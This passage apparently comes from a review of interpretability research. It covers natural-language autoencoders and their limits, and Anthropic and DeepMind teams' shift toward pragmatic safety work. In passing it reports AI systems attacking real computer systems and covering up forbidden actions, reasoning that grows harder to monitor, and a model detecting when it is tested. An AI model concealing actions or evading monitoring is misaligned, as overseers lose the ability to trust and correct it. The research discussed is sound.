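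NLAs can also produce false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. A reader can check that kind of claim against the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model represents as true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. They also worry that a model may be unable to express some of its information in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

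Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. The researchers consider anything much longer impractical.

NLAs weaken premise 3, because they extract useful information from an activation vector without first separating its overlapping features. They give much less reason to hope we can understand how a model works, because an NLA describes what a vector contains at one point but not how the model computed it, and the network that writes the description is itself a black box.

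### Changed priorities at the laboratories

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

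One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking".

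These reasons to want useful results soon would hold even if full decomposition were possible but slow, so the change is weak evidence that networks are unreadable. It does suggest that the team doesn't expect a complete account in time to help with current models.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The six included Engels and Chughtai, who had both written about the limits of studying activations with sparse dictionaries.

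In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks tied to a safety goal. His example was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. But researchers can steer a model without understanding it, so progress on such tasks may reveal little about whether its parts are readable.
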